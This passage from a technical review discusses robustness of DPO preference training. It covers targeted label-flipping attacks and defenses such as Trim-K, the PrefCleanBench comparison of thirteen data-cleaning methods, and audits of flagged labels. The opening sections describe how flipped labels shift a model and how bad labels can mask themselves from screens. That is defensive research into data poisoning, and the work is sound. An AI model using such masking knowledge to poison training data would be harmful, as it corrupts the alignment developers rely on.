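WDPO and KLDPO had the lowest divergence under the targeted attack. They were designed to handle changes in the population whose preferences the data record, and KLDPO gives extra weight to high-loss labels. But both moved the model by about 0.09 even when no labels were flipped.

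Trim-K deleted 30% of the 160,000 pairs, which amounted to 38% of the pairs that could affect training. The other 35,256 pairs had a score of exactly zero, which means that the encoder gave both responses the same features, so these pairs had no effect on training whether or not their labels were flipped. This probably happened because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response combined, so a long prompt would have cut off both responses.

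### Small attacks and the wrong K

Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the targeted attack on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets. The next table shows the divergence over the two responses in each test pair, so its numbers can't be compared with those above.

| Dataset | Labels flipped | DPO | Trim-K | DPO with penalty | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 5% | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
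| SHP | 30% | 0.110 | 0.126 | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| HH | 5% | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| HH | 30% | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.072 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | 30% | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.032 | 0.030 |

With 5% of the labels flipped, Trim-K with the penalty left the model at least twice as far from the clean model as the attack did with no defense. With 30% flipped, it helped, but the penalty alone helped almost as much. Trim-K without the penalty did not clearly beat DPO at any attack size on any dataset. Real attacks are more likely to flip a small share of labels, so the 5% results matter more in practice than the 30% results.

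The developer also has to choose $K$ without knowing how many labels are flipped. The guarantee no longer holds if $K$ is too low, and the method deletes more correct pairs than necessary if it is too high. With no flips and $K$ set to 48,000, Trim-K produced the divergence of 0.018 mentioned above, and Soft-Trim-K produced 0.007.

In another test, the researchers fixed a targeted attack at 20% of the labels and varied $K$. On HH, plain Trim-K's divergence rose from 0.082 with no trimming to 0.110 when it removed 32% of the pairs. The researchers selected the best $K$ by comparing each model with one trained on clean labels, which a developer under attack would not have. Plain Trim-K did best with no trimming in eight of nine runs. With the penalty, the best setting was usually 32%, well above the 20% of labels that were flipped, so the chosen $K$ should not be used to estimate how many labels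 are bad.

### When the features can change

If training changes the features as well as the weights on them, the effect of a flip is no longer constant. It becomes

$$\beta\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right],$$

which depends on the current parameters $\theta$. Its size is still the same for both versions of the label, but the ranking of the pairs can change during training, and the proofs no longer apply.

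Yang and colleagues also tried a nonlinear network with eight hidden units on top of fixed features. They scored the pairs once, before training, and flipped 30% of the labels in a targeted attack. The pattern was the same as before: the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.297 for plain Trim-K, 0.141 for DPO with the penalty and 0.115 for Trim-K with the penalty.

Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced the last figure to 0.106. After the first round, however, the scores come from a network trained on flipped labels, so bad labels can again influence which pairs the method removes.

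## Thirteen ways of cleaning real preference data

Planted flips show how many bad labels a method can find, but most developers have to clean datasets whose errors are unknown. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared thirteen cleaning methods on four such datasets, in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They judged each method by the quality of the language model trained on the cleaned data.

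The four datasets are HH (160,800 training pairs), UltraFeedback (54,825), HelpSteer2 (8,677) and PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996), which contains pairs of answers to harmful prompts. After cleaning, Yeh and Li trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the preferred responses, then trained it with DPO. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the new model's answers. GPT-4o also compared 200 of the answers with those of a model trained on the uncleaned data.

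### Three families of methods

Two methods use GPT-4o as a judge. It scores both responses in a pair from 1 to 10, and the label is suspect if the rejected response scores higher. One method removes suspect pairs and the other flips their labels.

Six methods use reward models. The reward-gap method trains eight models on the suspect dataset, averages their margins for each pair and treats the pairs with the lowest averages as errors. The two voting methods score both responses with six public reward models. The unanimous vote treats a label as suspect if all six models score the rejected response higher, and the majority vote does so if at least four do. Each of these three methods again has one version that removes the suspect pairs and one that flips their labels.

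The other five methods are heuristics. Two keep about 6,000 prompts, chosen for the number or variety of topic tags that a language model assigns to them. The other three measure how much the prompt helps a language model predict the response. One removes pairs whose preferred response the model predicts poorly or too easily, and the other two remove or flip pairs according to the difference in this measure between the two responses.

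The table gives the average reward of the trained models. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
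| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Many tags, keep 6,000 | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Varied tags, keep 6,000 | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Prediction difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
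| Difficulty difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets, but a higher reward does not prove that a method found wrong labels. The two tag methods do not use the labels, yet both beat the reward-gap method on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF. They also shorten training, since one pass through 6,000 pairs takes about 94 DPO updates, compared with about 2,500 for all of HH. The benchmark has no control that keeps 6,000 pairs at random.

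### Eight models trained on the suspect labels

The reward-gap method comes from *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, which averaged each pair's margin over ten models. About a quarter of the HH training pairs had a negative average margin. The researchers also asked GPT-4 to label validation pairs. It agreed with 16.4% of the original labels among the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54.4% where margins were near zero, and 95.6% among the 500 with the highest. This is good evidence that low margins indicate doubtful labels, but the models had not trained on those validation labels. When used for cleaning, the method has to judge labels that the models have trained on and may have memorized.

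Using several models does not prevent masking. Write a pair's margin under model $k$ as $m+b+e_k$, where $m$ is the margin that clean data would give, $b$ is the shift that bad labels cause in every model, and $e_k$ is random variation between training runs. The average over eight models is

$$m+b+\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}e_k.$$

If the runs vary independently, averaging the eight models divides the random part by about 2.8 but leaves $b$ unchanged. In the earlier example of flipped labels on advertising answers, all eight models would learn the wrong preference, and the method would remove the 40 honest labels first.

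The developer also has to decide how many pairs to remove. Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and their main results use the rate they considered best for each dataset. On HH, the reward was 6.14, 5.93, 6.33 and 6.06, respectively. On PKU-SafeRLHF, only the 20% rate beat no cleaning, and on UltraFeedback no rate did. The method improved the reward in 6 of 16 combinations of dataset and rate. A developer who could not compare the finished models might easily have picked a harmful rate.

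### Six models from outside

The voting method avoids this kind of masking if the six models have not trained on the suspect labels, but that may not always be the case. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method, mentions UltraFeedback as typical training data for such models, and UltraFeedback is one of the benchmark's four datasets.

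A committee is most useful if its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of six models picks the worse response 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least four of them reject a correct label only 1.7% of the time and a wrong label 90% of the time. Requiring all six to agree would catch only 26% of wrong labels. If the six models always make the same mistakes, the committee is no better than one model and rejects 20% of correct labels.

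In the 2024 study, eight models voted on the labels in HH. All eight rejected 7.1% of the labels, and five to seven rejected another 18.7%. A majority of the models rejected 39% of labels in the harmlessness part of the dataset and 21% in the helpfulness part. Three members of the research group then judged 40 pairs from each of four levels of agreement, with the option of answering that both responses were good or both were bad.

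Some of the labels that all eight models rejected were obvious errors. In one case, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original annotator preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys. Of the unanimously rejected labels that the three people also opposed, 64% were judged to be plain mistakes. Another 18% involved subjective questions or different standards, and in the remaining 18% both responses were harmful, wrong or irrelevant. The 64% excludes labels that the three people upheld, so it is not the precision of a unanimous vote.

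Yeh and Li also tested majority-vote removal with other training methods and models. It raised the average reward in 26 of 28 tests with seven alternatives to DPO, and in 11 of 16 tests with four other language models trained with DPO. Those 11 gains included all eight tests on HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three of the eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Cleaning HH on four H200 processors took less than 6 hours with majority-vote removal, compared with up to 16 hours with the reward gap.

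### Removing a label or flipping it

Five of the benchmark's screens have both a removal and a flipping version. Removal gave a higher reward in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The largest difference was on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removal by majority vote raised the reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while flipping the same labels lowered it to 3.18.

The DPO loss helps to explain why flipping is risky. Suppose the model gives the better response a margin of $\mu$ over the worse one, and let $s=\sigma(\mu)$. A wrong label pulls the scores the wrong way with strength $s$, and a correct one pulls them the right way with strength $1-s$. Removing a wrong label therefore gains $s$, and flipping it gains 1. A false alarm costs $1-s$ if the developer removes the label and 1 if the developer flips it. If a share $q$ of the flagged labels is really wrong, the average benefit per flagged label is

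$$\text{removal: } qs-(1-q)(1-s)=q+s-1,\qquad \text{flipping: } q-(1-q)=2q-1.$$

Removal helps if $q$ is above $1-s$, and flipping beats removal only if $q$ is above $s$.

| Margin for the better response | Cost of a false alarm, removal | Cost of a false alarm, flipping | Precision above which removal helps | Precision above which flipping beats removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
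| 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1 | 5% | 95% |

Once the model has learned the right order, removing a correct label does far less harm than flipping it. In the benchmark, a wrongly flipped pair does further damage because the model first learns to imitate the preferred responses, and the flip gives it the worse answer to copy.

The calculation assumes that one response is better than the other. Yeh and Li looked at 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings, vague questions and a request for product descriptions without any product data. Some of the flagged labels were correct. When both responses are useless, removing the pair solves the problem but flipping its label doesn't.

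The same problem is common in PKU-SafeRLHF, whose labels mark the safer of two responses even when both are unsafe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini classified 82.2% of the preferred responses as unsafe in a version with 43,452 pairs. Flipping the label on such a pair often replaces an unsafe preferred response with a worse one.

But this does not fully explain the collapse. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected also lowered the reward, to 3.27, even though majority-vote removal deletes those same pairs and more. The pairs that the unanimous vote leaves can't be the whole cause either, because the uncleaned dataset also contains them and scored 6.32. Two other reward models also rated the answers of all three collapsed models as worse, but GPT-4o rated the majority-flip model's answers at least as good as the uncleaned model's in 55%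 of comparisons. That figure counts ties in favour of the majority-flip model, so two equally good models would usually score above 50%. The benchmark reports no results from repeated training runs, which might show whether the collapse was a fluke.

Flipping labels can work when a screen is precise enough. On HH, flipping the unanimously rejected labels gave a reward of 6.84, compared with 6.28 for removing them.

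### How many flagged labels are wrong

Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark can't measure recall or false alarms, because nobody knows which labels in the four datasets are correct. They call for a benchmark with partly verified labels. Researchers have since checked samples of flagged labels, though often with language models instead of people.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the HH training data by comparing each label with those of similar pairs.

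1. For each pair, find the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts.
2. Measure the probability that Qwen3.5-9B, a language model, gives to the recorded label, first without an example and then with each of the 15 labelled pairs as an example.
3. Average the changes in log-probability and compare the result with the same average for the neighbours.
4. Flag the 5.3% of pairs whose results are most extreme in either direction.

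Another language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that most reduced the probability of the pair's label. It judged 32.4% of the flagged labels wrong, and 14.9% of randomly chosen labels. By this standard, about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. If the random sample is representative, HH contains about 24,000 labels that Gemini would judge wrong, and the screen found 2,750 of them, a recall of about 11%.

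The screen also relies on the neighbours' labels, which come from the same suspect dataset, so a group of similar bad labels could make a good one look wrong. Its detection score for ranking errors was 0.657, lower than the 0.706 for the usual method, ordinary DPO loss after 600 training steps. The screen's advantage is that it can run before training.

Song and colleagues also audited the HH test data, where Gemini judged 31.5% of flagged labels wrong, compared with 18.4% of randomly chosen ones. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the flagged pairs, and all three models reached the same verdict on only 48% of them. Of the 191 labels that Gemini judged wrong in this review, all three models judged only 38 wrong.

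Retraining Qwen3.5-9B gave similar results with removal and with flipping. Accuracy on the original test labels was 68.45% without cleaning and 68.76% after deleting the labels Gemini had rejected. Another version flipped the rejected labels where the other response was better and deleted the pairs where neither response was good. Two runs of this version, on slightly different software, reached 68.55% and 68.96%, so the runs differed by more than the treatments did. Flipping was safer here than in PrefCleanBench because Gemini had first cleared most of the false alarms.

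*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a small study of grammar corrections, used human judges to check its labels. Three language models labelled pairs of corrections, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. Four people then judged 50 kept and 50 discarded pairs. They reached a consensus on 31 of the kept pairs and contradicted the label on 7 of them (23%). They reached a consensus on 19 of the discarded pairs and contradicted the label on 8 of them (42%). These numbers are too small to show reliably that the discarded labels were worse. Even if they were, flipping those 19 labels would have corrected 8 and spoiled 11.

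In the earlier check, human judges disagreed with about half of the HH labels that influence functions had flagged. Both human checks show that a screen can flag many labels that people would uphold. But the checks used different tasks and different ways of choosing labels, so their figures can't be used to decide which screen is best.

### Shared tastes and minority preferences

The scores in PrefCleanBench may favour cleaners that tend to prefer the same answers as the scorers. A reward model scores the results of cleaning by other reward models, and one of the two additional scorers has the same design as a member of the voting committee. GPT-4o both cleans the data and judges the finished models, with the same instructions in both roles. Even so, its removal method reached a win-or-tie rate of only 49% on HH. Yeh and Li also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with people's on 50 HH examples and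 found significant agreement. This supports using GPT-4o to judge answers on that dataset, but it does not verify any of the labels that the methods removed.

Yeh and Li warn that automated cleaning can remove minority viewpoints, but you can't tell from average reward when this happens. For example, if all six committee models and the final scorer favour long answers, majority-vote removal deletes sincere votes for short ones, yet the cleaning appears to improve the model.

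Filtering out annotators instead of individual labels can also change whose views the data represent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in two datasets that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful. They argue that inconsistent answers may not express real preferences, in which case the new majority could be more accurate. But people may also answer inconsistently because they interpret the question differently, and removing them would then exclude their point of view along with the noise.
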